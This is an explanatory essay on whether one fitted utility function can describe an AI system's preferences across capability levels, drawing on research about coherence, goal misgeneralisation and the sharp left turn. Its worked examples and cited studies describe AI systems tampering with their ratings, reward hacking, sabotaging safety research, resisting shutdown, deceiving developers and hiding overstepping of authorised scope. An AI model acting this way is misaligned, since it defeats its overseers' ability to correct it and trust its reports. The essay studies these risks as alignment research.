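# Finding one utility function that describes an AI system's values at different capability levels

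## The proposal and the concepts it needs

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome so that an agent prefers one outcome to another exactly when the first has the higher number. Decision theorists and economists have long used such functions to describe people's choices. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) fitted them to the choices of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Saying that a model "prefers" an outcome describes a pattern in its choices and implies nothing about feeling or experience.

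Developers mostly judge an AI system by its behaviour in the situations on which they trained and tested it. Under one proposal, researchers would also look for a utility function that describes the system's choices at a low level of capability, check whether the same function still describes them at a high level, and then ask whether a system with those preferences is acceptable. A capability level is a position on some stated scale of ability, such as model size, stage of training or benchmark score. The case for accepting the system would then no longer rest entirely on good behaviour within the training distribution (the situations it met in training and how often it met them). That matters if the motives that earn high reward in training lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems, a worry that Joe Carlsmith's *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* describes and partly endorses.

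The proposal draws on four texts. Mazeika and colleagues provide a method for fitting the utility function and results from models of many sizes. The forum post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* sets out the assumption behind the high-capability half of the proposal, that as AI improves well past the human level, it will behave more and more as if it were maximising some utility function. Vladimir Mikulik's *Utility ≠ Reward*, an essay adapted from a 2019 talk, describes two ways to find out what a trained system is itself pursuing. One is to study its decisions from outside, for instance by inverse reinforcement learning (inferring the reward function that best explains observed behaviour). The other is to look inside the system for the algorithm. Mikulik leaned towards looking inside, but the proposal mostly studies decisions from outside. Scott Garrabrant's *Robustness to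 Scale* (2018) is the source of the requirement that a safety plan keep working when capability changes.

### Preference and the utility theorem

Decision theory starts from comparisons between pairs of options. An agent weakly prefers A to B if it ranks A at least as high as B. It is indifferent between them if it also ranks B at least as high as A, and otherwise it strictly prefers A. Preferences are *complete* if, for every pair of options, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. They are *transitive* if, whenever the agent weakly prefers A to B and B to C, it also weakly prefers A to C.

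How strong an assumption completeness is depends on what a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes two interpretations. If a preference is simply a choice, any agent that has to choose automatically has complete preferences. If a preference is a judgement about which option is better, completeness looks doubtful, because it is not obvious that anyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty.

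Mazeika and colleagues present an AI model with two outcomes and instruct it to answer only "A" or "B", so they get an answer even when the model may have no settled ranking of the two. They therefore repeat each question, with the options in both orders, and record how often the model picks each one. But the counts alone do not show whether an even split means that the model is indifferent between the outcomes or that it has no settled ranking of them.

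The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. If it holds A, it will trade A for B, then B for C, and then give up C plus a small sum to get A back. It ends up with A again but less money, even though every trade followed its preferences. Some philosophers still reject transitivity. Someone might compare cars A and B on speed, B and C on safety, and A and C on beauty, and form cyclic preferences without any obvious mistake. According to the encyclopedia, John Broome replies that if the context changes what an option is like for the chooser, the description of the option should include the context. But if researchers fitting a utility function to data may redescribe the outcomes after they see a cycle, no cycle can count as evidence against that function.

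If preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, a utility function can represent their order. But order alone is not enough for risky choices. A 50-50 gamble between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while one between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. If only the order matters, we can renumber the 5 as 10, which raises the second gamble's average to 5 and makes it look better instead.

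Lotteries fix this. The encyclopedia's example is a person who ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam. Offer this person either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until they are indifferent. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up the scale: with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok is 0.75. This is also the lottery's *expected utility*, the sum of the utilities of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability:

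EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + …

The construction takes for granted that people rank lotteries by expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed which preferences allow it. They impose four axioms on preferences over lotteries, counting a certain outcome as a lottery with one prize:

1. *Completeness*: the agent can rank any two lotteries, ties included.
2. *Transitivity*: the rankings contain no cycles.
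3. *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. *Independence*: if the agent weakly prefers A to B, it also weakly prefers a mixture of A and C to a mixture of B and C in the same proportions, whatever C is.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The function is unique up to positive scaling and shifting, meaning that any other function whose expected value gives the same rankings equals a·u + b, where a is positive and b is any number. The function describes the agent's preferences but not how the agent makes its choices, and the agent need not compute u or anything like it.

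Preferences can be stable and carefully considered and still violate the axioms. In a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais, a person draws one of 100 tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many people take the certain sum. The second choice is the same except that the 66 tickets now pay nothing under either option, so one option pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and the other pays $2,500 on 33. Many of the same people now choose the option with the larger prize. Because the 66 tickets pay the same under both options in each choice, switching violates independence, and no utility function over sums of money yields both choices. So an AI system's choices could refute the claim that a utility function describes it, even if those choices are perfectly stable.

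The uniqueness clause matters for comparisons between capability levels. Suppose researchers fit one function to a small model and another to a large one, and every number in the second is four times the corresponding number in the first, plus one. The two functions count as the same. They would differ if the relative distances between utilities differed, for example if Bangkok's utility were three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's in one function and only half in the other. The numbers also do not show whether the large model cares more about everything than the small one does, just as the utility functions of two people with identical preferences would not reveal that one finds Cardiff a dream come true and the other finds it the best of a bad lot.

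### Utility, reward and value

Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring what it does, uses two terms related to utility. A *reward* applies to a single state or step. *Value*, in the technical sense, is the expected sum of future rewards from a given point onwards, often with later rewards counting for less. Utility applies to an outcome, which may be a whole history of events.

Turning utility into reward is easy if the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. One sets the reward for each step equal to the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history, and the rewards then add up to the utility of the whole. For a reward that depends on the current step alone, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, prove that preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom as well as the usual four. Take any two histories and put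 the same step t in front of both. The axiom requires that the gap in utility between them shrink by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, or stay as it was. Utility then takes the form

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h),

that is, the reward for this step plus the discounted utility of the rest.

Reasonable goals can violate the fifth axiom. Suppose an agent should delete some files only with permission. Let deletion after permission have utility 1, deletion without permission −1, and leaving the files alone 0 in either case. Deleting the files is then 1 worse than leaving them alone without permission, and 1 better with it. The factor γ would have to be −1, which the axiom excludes. A per-step reward can express this goal only if the agent's observation at the moment of deletion includes a record of the permission, so that the two deletions count as different steps. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement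 Learning* (2024) adds that writing a goal as a reward already excludes goals whose parts are incomparable or incommensurable. Inferring a per-step reward from an AI's behaviour therefore assumes more than fitting a utility function to its choices, and may fail even if the system's preferences are coherent.

The reward that developers use in training is also distinct from what the trained system pursues, so knowing the reward function is not enough to identify the utility function. Mikulik compares training to evolution, which selected humans for replication but produced people who mostly do not care about replication as such (if they did, gamete donation would be far more popular). In standard reinforcement learning, the training procedure uses the reward to adjust the system between actions, and the system selects each action without access to the reward. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the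 optimization target* (2022) likewise treats utility as a ranking of outcomes and reward as something that shapes the agent's cognition. Developers also train reward models on human feedback and use them to steer a language model's output, and Mazeika and colleagues warn against mistaking these reward models for the language model's own values.

### Learned utility functions, and whose they are

The phrase "learned utility function" has two meanings. In Beren Millidge's *AGI will have learnt utility functions*, it refers to a component that an AI acquires in training. Millidge argues against the view of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a planner with a fixed, built-in utility function. Suppose designers want to build in the goal of maximising paperclips. If the function takes the AI's observations as input, paperclips count only while the AI observes them, and adding a sensor can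 break the function. If it takes the AI's internal model of the world as input, the designers have to know in advance how a future superintelligence will represent things, and the function fails once that representation changes. Millidge concludes that advanced AI will have to learn its utility function from data, though he concedes that he cannot prove it.

He is fairly hopeful about what happens as the system becomes more capable. If the same kind of neural network learns both the skills and the utility function, he argues, the two should generalise to about the same extent. A planner that pushes the learned function beyond its reliable range should then mostly act incoherently rather than competently pursue some alien goal. A commenter on the post objected that optimal decisions are coherent with respect to *any* utility function, so an agent with a broken one would probably still act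 coherently but pursue something bizarre. The objection seems right for a system that actually plans by maximising utility.

The other meaning is a description that researchers fit to a system's choices from outside. Another commenter on Millidge's post called a utility function in this sense a map in the observers' heads, meant to track the agent's behaviour. A system might have a learned evaluator inside it but plan so badly that no function fits its choices well, or it might have no such component and still choose consistently enough for a good fit. Mazeika and colleagues argue that language models also contain internal structures through which they rank outcomes, but a good fit to the choices does not establish this. Below, "utility function" means the fitted description unless the context plainly concerns a component.

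The utility function in the proposal describes an AI's choices, whereas much earlier work aimed to learn what humans want. Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) defines its subject as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour, which an AI then maximises to do better by people than they could do for themselves. The methods are largely the same as those for studying an AI, including inverse reinforcement learning, but errors have different consequences. In ambitious value learning the AI acts on the function, so a small error can lead directly to bad results. Under the proposal people use the function to judge the AI, so an error gives them false confidence or a false alarm.

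An AI system is in some ways easier to study than a human. To set aside practical problems, Shah assumes that researchers could place a human in arbitrarily complicated simulated environments, with fake memories, and observe what happens. Researchers routinely do something close to this with language models, since they can write almost any situation into the prompt and run the same model on it a thousand times. However, the model may not respond to an invented situation as it would to a real one.

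### Robustness to scale

Garrabrant wrote about robustness to scale in designs for AI systems, and the proposal applies his idea to descriptions of them. His post is short and, he says, meant to communicate a concept rather than to persuade. He is very worried about plans that lack this robustness, partly because he thinks AI is early on its capability curve and may become much more capable quickly. He also grants that robustness to scale is very hard to achieve, and that people may have to rely on systems without it and take care not to push them too far.

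A plan is robust to *scaling up* if it does not depend on the AI being weak. Garrabrant checks this by imagining that the AI actually maximised whatever it is optimising for. A plan may fail because the AI becomes clever enough to do its task in a disastrous way that nobody thought of, or because it finds a way around the restrictions that had made good behaviour its best option. Researchers can apply the same check to a fitted utility function by asking which outcomes score highest, including outcomes that no current model could bring about. If a function fails this check but accurately describes a system at every level of capability, the researchers have learned that the system is dangerous.

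Robustness to *scaling down* means that the plan does not depend on the AI being strong, or at least fails gracefully when the AI is weak. Garrabrant imagines a system that predicts humans and takes only the actions that the predicted humans would approve of. The system behaves well if its predictions are perfect, but otherwise errors multiply as predictions build on one another, and it may end up optimising for what looks like a random goal. A milder version of this problem arises when fitting a utility function. A weak model misreads questions and answers erratically, so a function that fits its stronger successor may predict the weak model's choices badly even where the underlying preferences have not changed.

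Robustness to *relative scale* concerns parts of a system that have to keep pace with each other. If one part suggests plans and another looks for flaws in them, a suggester that grows much stronger than its checker may find plans that exploit the checker's blind spots. Under the proposal, the checker is the researchers' procedure, which consists of the questions they ask, the outcomes they list, and any weaker model they use to grade the answers. A system that becomes too capable for that procedure to check could give answers that fit an acceptable utility function but choose quite differently when its choices take effect.

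## Why a function that holds across capability levels could reassure more than good behaviour in training

Two hypothetical AI systems do tasks for a person who rates the results. Each chooses as if it had a utility function over three outcomes. Both functions assign 10 to honest work and 2 to shirking, but one assigns −50 to tampering with the rating and the other assigns +30. While neither system can tamper, both always do honest work, so nobody can tell them apart by watching their choices. Once both can tamper, the system that assigns +30 to tampering changes its rating, while the other keeps doing honest work.

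The change can be sudden even if ability grows gradually. Suppose an attempt to tamper succeeds with probability p, and a failed attempt is worth the same as shirking. For the system that gives tampering +30, an attempt has expected utility

30p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 28p,

which exceeds the 10 from honest work once p is above 2/7, or about 29%. At 28% the system always works honestly, and at 29% it always tampers. If the developers punish failed attempts so that failure has utility −20, the threshold rises to 60%. The punishment makes the system behave well for longer, but its preferences are as they were. For the system that gives tampering −50, honest work is the better choice at every value of p.

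Anyone who knew the two functions could say in advance which system to worry about. The argument for the proposal generalises from cases like this one:

1. Good behaviour in training and testing shows what a system chooses among the options it has there.
2. Greater capability brings new options, some of them dangerous.
3. A utility function can cover outcomes that the system cannot yet bring about, and so predict what it will choose when it can.
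4. If one function has described a system's choices at several capability levels, it will probably describe them at the next.
5. The function ranks dangerous outcomes low enough that the system would not choose them.

Therefore the system will probably keep behaving acceptably as it becomes more capable. Few people would dispute the premise that greater capability brings new options, but the other premises need more defence.

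### What good behaviour leaves open

The best-known early demonstrations that good behaviour can hide the wrong goal used small agents in video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully. In another game, the agent had to open chests with keys. Chests outnumbered keys by two to one in training, so the agent could use every key it picked up. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for.

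The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" lead to the same moves on every CoinRun training level, just as the two utility functions above agree until tampering becomes possible. But in this experiment the agent's situation changed while its ability stayed the same. A utility function fitted to the agent's choices on the training levels would have been as ambiguous as the behaviour itself. Researchers had to separate the coin from the end of the level to learn which goal the agent had, and the failure became rarer when they also did this in some of the training levels. So a fitted function adds evidence beyond good behaviour in training only if the fitting includes choices between outcomes that the system never had to choose between in training.

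In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt varied the capability of agents by changing the size of the network, the length of training, the precision of the available actions or the noise in the observations. They trained the agents on nine flawed rewards across four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose management and an Atari game. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward but achieved less of what the designers wanted. Sometimes the change was abrupt. In one traffic task, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to let cars merge onto a motorway. Networks above a certain size learned to hold cars back on the slip road, which raised the average speed by keeping motorway traffic fast while the waiting cars stood still.

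Anyone who had extrapolated from the smaller networks' driving would have been wrong about how the larger ones drove. But the reward had stayed the same, and someone who knew it could have asked what traffic looks like when average speed is as high as possible. This is the strongest experimental support for not relying on behaviour alone, though the researchers had written the reward themselves and did not need to infer it. They also trained every agent on the same reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether language models' preferences stay the same as the models grow.

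Later work on language models found that training can change much more than the behaviour it targets. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, review a series of 2025 studies on this effect, known as emergent misalignment. Models that learned a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, went on to give harmful advice, deceive people or sabotage safety research in unrelated settings. In one study, models read about reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring) and were then trained on tasks where it was possible. They learned to do it, and at roughly the same point in training they began trying to sabotage safety work. A function fitted before such training might no longer describe the model afterwards, even if the model had not become more capable.

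The premise that a utility function can cover outcomes beyond a system's reach is easier to defend. Mazeika and colleagues describe outcomes to a model in words, and a model that could never tamper with its rating can still answer a question about tampering. Similarly, a person with no idea how to make a super-plague can be firmly against making one. Steven Byrnes uses this example in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* to explain why some people expect good preferences to extend further than ability does. But the answer a model gives beforehand may not predict its later choice. A weak model may hardly understand the question, and a strong one may not act as it said it would.

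### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022) most directly challenges the premise that a function that has held at several capability levels will hold at the next. He expects that at some point an AI will generalise so well that it masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, far outside anything it trained on. He calls this a "sharp left turn" and predicts that the system's good behaviour will not survive it.

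He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its AI in games and simulations. The system pursues goals that its operators describe in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, and answers moral questions as well as it answers others. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the system's capabilities increase sharply. The training that stopped it from convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely still works, but the training that made it accept shutdown fails.

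Soares explains the difference by arguing that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so capable systems tend to converge on them. A system's goals can vary freely, and nothing comparable pulls them towards what the developers want. Worse, a capable system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down, and that reason works against whatever habits the developers trained in. His main analogy, like Mikulik's, is human evolution. When people came to understand reproductive fitness, they did not start eating for its sake, and they invented condoms to prevent pregnancy.

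At such a moment, the example system could keep its utility function and act on the +30 that nobody had asked about, or its preferences could change as it learned to reason better. Soares writes about both alignment that turns out to have been shallow and growing capability that breaks alignment. A careful search at a low capability level could find the +30 in advance, but not preferences that the system does not have yet.

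In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope replies that humans leapt ahead for a reason that does not apply to AI. Without culture, almost everything an animal learns dies with it, and only slow genetic change carries over. Pope estimates that a human brain makes about two updates per second, or 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. If culture passes on even one ten-thousandth of what people learn, knowledge builds up about 100,000 times faster than through genes, so progress sped up sharply once culture began. AI developers do not put a billion times more effort into a learner than into the process that shapes it and then delete the learner, so Pope sees no similar untapped source of rapid progress in AI.

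He also rejects the analogy that treats ancient people as an AI in training and modern people as the same AI in deployment. Modern people learn from birth in the modern world, so the right comparison is to two separate training runs in different environments. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* adds another difference: evolution could not make humans want fitness itself because they lacked the concept until recently, whereas a language model learns what people mean by honesty and helpfulness early in its training.

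Pope thinks AI could improve very fast if AI systems do AI research or gather their own training data, but he expects alignment to carry over. He lists eight alignment techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and eleven capability advances, such as better rules for scaling up models and more stable training. He expects no catastrophic interference in any of the 88 pairings of a technique with an advance. This forecast is less comforting than it looks, because most of the advances make training cheaper or more stable, and none by itself gives a system a dangerous new ability.

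Pope holds that once we understand the mechanism behind the human case and see that AI lacks it, we should not cite evolution at all when forecasting AI. Some critics think this goes too far. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that the same standard would rule out most arguments from historical cases. That seems right, although a historical case should still count for less if its mechanism does not carry over to AI. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* reaches Soares's conclusion without appealing to evolution. Neural network training favours simple solutions, and on this view that preference helps "acting smart" to generalise more than it helps "acting aligned with human values". The main danger would then be a system that knows what its supervisors want but does something else.

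Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy, and replaces it with a fictional designer, Ev, who builds humans 100,000 years ago and gives them drives that work well in the Africa of that time. She returns to find ice cream, video games and birth control. She had not foreseen the new situations that humans would create for themselves by generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them. An AI that did the same would keep producing new options and new ways of seeing its old ones. Experiments and logic would correct its false beliefs in each new situation, but nothing similar would correct its values. Human supervision might, though Ev did not supervise her humans, and Byrnes is mostly pessimistic that people could keep up with the AI.

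The debate depends on how far a system moves beyond the conditions in which its developers can check it. A function that described a series of chatbots, none of them able to do much harm, would not persuade Soares, who expects weak systems to score better and better on alignment measures and create a false sense of security. He admits that this makes his view hard to test in time, but says he might change his mind if systems passed certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn. The most informative comparison is therefore between a model that has crossed such a threshold and a weaker one that has not.

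### Whether "aligned" means anything apart from capability

Stuart Armstrong doubts that a system can stay "aligned" as its capacity grows, because he doubts that the word has a meaning independent of capacity. He raises this objection in *ALBA*, a forum post about Paul Christiano's proposal of the same name. In that proposal, a human trains an AI, the AI helps build a slower but wiser decision-maker, and that decision-maker trains the next AI in the human's place. The process repeats with increasingly capable systems.

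Armstrong supposes a reward function r that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in a few unusual ones people have thought of. In the best case, each AI passes r on to the next without distortion, until one is powerful enough to take over. It takes over with its overseer's full agreement, pushes the world into circumstances nobody considered, and maximises r there, probably with disastrous results. Since r never changed, the first AI was in one sense already misaligned.

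Christiano answers that an aligned system is one that tries its best to do what people want, whatever its competence. If an AI chose r for its successor when people could clearly see that maximising r was against their interests, it would not have been trying its best. Armstrong replies that finding out what people want in exotic situations is the core of the problem. Christiano thinks an AI can do without that knowledge. He does not know what Armstrong really wants even in everyday life, but he can still try to help him get it. Christiano grants that a trained system may generalise catastrophically to situations it has not seen, and Armstrong says this probably sums up his whole objection. Christiano sees this as a general problem of making machine learning reliable, which one can study separately from the choice of reward.

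Part of this objection does not apply to utility functions. A utility function ranks outcomes whether or not the agent can reach them, so it is clear what it means for a system to have the same function at two capability levels. Whether the function is acceptable still depends on capability. Armstrong's r would be acceptable if the system could only affect ordinary life, but not if it could remake the world. So anyone who calls a function acceptable has to say up to what level of capability, and has to have examined the outcomes a system could bring about at that level. Armstrong's example also shows that stability alone does not make a function acceptable, since r never changes.

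### The case for relying on behaviour

Developers may not need a utility function if they can train good behaviour that carries over to new situations. Jagadeesh and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, offer the best evidence for this. They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about irreversible harm and corrigibility (remaining open to correction), and twelve domains such as health, law and engineering. A language model wrote realistic conversations in which the traits were hard to show. In one, a director wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots before an important visit in 50 minutes, which would require installing new firmware while most of the robots are busy. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer.

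The researchers trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing. One spent 5% of its training on these conversations, with rewards for showing the traits, and the rest on standard tasks. The other did only standard tasks. As expected, the trait-trained model scored higher on new conversations of the same kind (0.607 against 0.406). The trait-trained model also did better on 44 of 53 independently constructed evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and the model was significantly worse on three evaluations.

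To test how far the effect extended, the researchers trained another model only on conversations about health. It beat the standard model on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On impossible coding tasks, which can lead a model to fake success, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The improvement came from the reward rather than the topics of the conversations. When the researchers used the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, whereas rewarding the traits improved seven.

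The improved behaviour also held up better against attempts to undo it. A prompt telling the models to act as a bad medical adviser cut the standard model's average score on health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's from 0.455 to 0.336. Training on bad medical advice lowered the trait-trained model's broader alignment scores less than it lowered a comparison model's. But the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, so the benefit may come from reinforcement learning in general.

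Refusals explain some of the gain. The trait-trained model refused or partly refused 23.9% of the time on alignment evaluations, against 13.2% for the standard model, and its refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Yet where neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. A model might also behave well because it recognises a test, and Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that this may play a part. On 16 evaluations drawn from real use of OpenAI's products, the trait-trained model did better on 14, but by only 3.6 percentage points on average.

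These results weaken the claim that training shapes behaviour only in the situations it covers. They do not cover the step in the tampering example. The models met new subjects and new temptations, but the researchers compared models trained with equal computing, and neither gained a dangerous power that the other lacked. Nor do the results reveal a single set of values behind the behaviour. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average rank correlation of only 0.107. That is more than chance would produce, and one common factor accounted for 28.2% of the variation, but it is a long way from a system whose every choice follows from one ranking of outcomes. (Noisy evaluations would also lower the correlations.)

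Joe Carlsmith gives a theoretical reason why good behaviour of this kind might be enough. He accepts that small errors in an AI's values could be fatal if it optimises the whole future according to them. But he thinks developers should aim for systems that follow instructions and reject options for going rogue, and that such systems can tolerate more error. Suppose one AI is motivated by honesty and another by "schmonesty", an odd concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The second AI is safe so long as the two concepts agree in the dangerous situations it actually faces. Similarly, an image classifier can recognise new pictures of cats even if it doesn't process them quite as people do.

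Carlsmith argues that a system needs to be corrigible only in the setting where people use it, not at every level of capability. Developers might raise a system's capability while it has no way to go rogue, test it at the new level, and only then trust it with more. If that works, they have less need for a utility function that predicts how the system will behave when it becomes more capable.

His argument also creates a problem for the search itself. An agent that refuses to lie does not necessarily want to reduce the number of lies, even its own. It may refuse to lie now even if this will lead it to tell five lies later. Similarly, an agent that counts each act of tampering as −50 would tamper once to prevent two later acts, since −50 is better than −100, while an agent that simply refuses to tamper would not. A utility function that penalises tampering now can describe the second agent,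 but it has to change from moment to moment. So a safe system may fail the search for one constant function, and that failure alone would be no reason to think it dangerous.

Carlsmith still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in systems smarter than people, and he does not claim that any of this makes powerful AI safe. A system with an ambitious goal may find a harmful way to achieve it that its prohibitions don't cover, or it may behave well to mislead its developers. Strange motives make both harder to foresee.

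Tests of behaviour can also catch a fault without explaining it. Suppose a developer's internal tests show that a new model does not reliably stay within the scope that the developer has authorised. Staying within that scope is close to the centre of what Carlsmith wants from a safe system, so the tests would have caught an important fault. But they would not show why the model overstepped. It may have misjudged the limits, or it may have preferred outcomes outside them. More training on where the limits are would help in the first case, but in the second it might only teach the model to hide its overstepping. A utility function that predicted when the model overstepped could help to distinguish the two cases.

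### Three conditions for reassurance

A utility function could add to the evidence from good behaviour, then, if it met three conditions.

*It predicts choices.* The function has to predict decisions that the researchers did not use to fit it, including decisions with real consequences. For the example systems, these must include the choice between honest work and tampering, since any function that assigns 10 to work and 2 to shirking fits the other choices, whatever value it gives tampering. If the function predicts only what a system says, the system could value tampering at +30 and report −50.

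*The function stays the same.* The utility function fitted to the weaker system must also predict the stronger system's choices, and the functions fitted to the two systems may differ only in scale or zero point. They must match on tampering and other dangerous outcomes in particular, because a close match across hundreds of harmless outcomes could hide a reversal on the few dangerous ones.

*Its content is acceptable.* People have to examine which of the outcomes within the stronger system's reach the function ranks highest, and decide whether they would accept them. Measures of fit and stability don't show whether those outcomes are acceptable. If the function assigns tampering a utility of +30 at every capability level and predicts every choice perfectly, it is stable and fits perfectly, but the system will still tamper once it is likely enough to succeed.

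## Whether greater capability makes one utility function a better description

All three conditions apply only if some utility function fits the system's choices. A weak system may have none, since its choices can be erratic or contradictory. Many AI safety writers expect one to emerge as systems improve, because an agent with contradictory preferences undermines its own goals.

### The coherence argument

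As the money pump showed, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can lose money through trades it prefers. If each trade costs 1, a full cycle leaves it holding what it started with and down 3. An agent clever enough to see this coming would stop trading, and developers who wanted a useful system would try to train the habit out of it. The general version is known as the coherence argument:

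1. Unless an agent's choices fit the maximisation of expected utility, it is liable to follow a *dominated* strategy, meaning one that leaves it worse off than another in some respect it cares about and better off in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So the choices of sufficiently advanced AI systems will fit the maximisation of expected utility.

Even if this is right, it doesn't settle which function the system ends up with. The agent above can escape its cycle by reversing any one of its three preferences. Reversing its preference for C over A gives the ranking A, B, C; reversing A over B gives B, C, A; and reversing B over C gives C, A, B. The agent can therefore end up with any of three coherent rankings, each with a different favourite, and its earlier preferences alone don't show which. The argument supports the hope that some function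 will fit a capable system, but gives no reason to expect that a function fitted to a weaker version will still fit.

The pressure towards coherence is also uneven. A cycle in an agent's preferences does no harm unless somebody, or something in the agent's circumstances, offers the trades that exploit it. Training might therefore remove cycles among everyday outcomes but leave those among outcomes that never come up, which include most of the dangerous ones. A more careful version of the argument is only that people won't be able to name a strong system's inconsistencies in advance, because enough optimisation would remove any flaw that people can foresee.

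### Preferences with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, rejects the first premise and examines the theorems people often cite to defend it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about which preferences an expected-utility function can represent, and it does not involve dominated strategies. The Complete Class Theorem does, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start. That leaves money pumps, which are arguments whose assumptions may be false. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives a money pump for each of the four axioms, but those for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. The premise therefore depends on whether an agent with incomplete preferences must end up pursuing dominated strategies.

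Thornley illustrates incompleteness with an agent that has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the agent were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg, just as adding a dollar to one of two ten-dollar pots would make it prefer that pot. If the dollar makes no difference, the agent has a *preferential gap*. Researchers could use the same test on a language model that picks each of two outcomes half the time, by adding a small bonus to one outcome and asking again. An indifferent model should start to favour the improved outcome, though with noisy answers it may take many repetitions to see the shift.

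In a money pump against such an agent, the agent starts with the egg and a dollar. Someone offers to swap these for the album, and then to swap the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, so it may accept both and end up a dollar poorer. It can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It would then refuse the egg alone, because it has already given up the egg and the dollar. Thornley proves that this rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

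This agent is competent and nobody can exploit it, yet a search for its utility function could fail. If it has always owned the album, it may accept the egg in exchange, but if it gave up the egg and a dollar to get the album, it will refuse. The two prizes are the same in both cases, so a function that assigns one number to each prize cannot explain the difference. Researchers would have to record what the agent had turned down earlier.

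Some readers replied that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem should still be called a coherence theorem, since its axioms describe ways to avoid working against oneself. That settles little, because completeness is the axiom in dispute. Thornley's argument shows that a capable agent need not have a utility function, but not that training will produce agents with gaps in their preferences and a rule for managing them. The Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* page lists two posts whose titles sound opposed, Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* and Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. They could both be true, because training can push a system towards coherence without ever making it fully coherent.

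Developers might also choose not to push a system towards a single utility function. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that maximising expected utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency. They suggest building tool-like systems with locally coherent preferences that no single utility function can represent. For example, a coding assistant might rank possible repairs to a program consistently without ranking repairs against translations. Researchers would then find a utility function if they looked only at its preferences among repairs, but not if they looked at its preferences across all tasks.

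Such a system could also be described by a model that gives each option several numbers instead of one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list models of this kind for incomplete human preferences. Suppose the first number stands for market value and the second for sentimental value, and the agent prefers one option to another only if it is at least as high on both and higher on at least one. With the egg at (8, 1), the egg plus a dollar at (8.1, 1) and the album at (1, 9), the agent prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg without it, but ranks neither against the album. If a description of this kind held from one capability level to the next, people could still use it as a warning of dangerous preferences, though it would make no prediction where the numbers conflict.

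### When a good fit means nothing

Any system perfectly maximises some utility function if the function may range over entire histories. For the agent that keeps paying to go round in circles, the function can assign 1 to the complete history in which the agent pays for C, then B, then A, and so on, and 0 to every other history. For a rock, it can assign 1 to lying still. So the claim that some such function describes an AI system doesn't rule out any behaviour.

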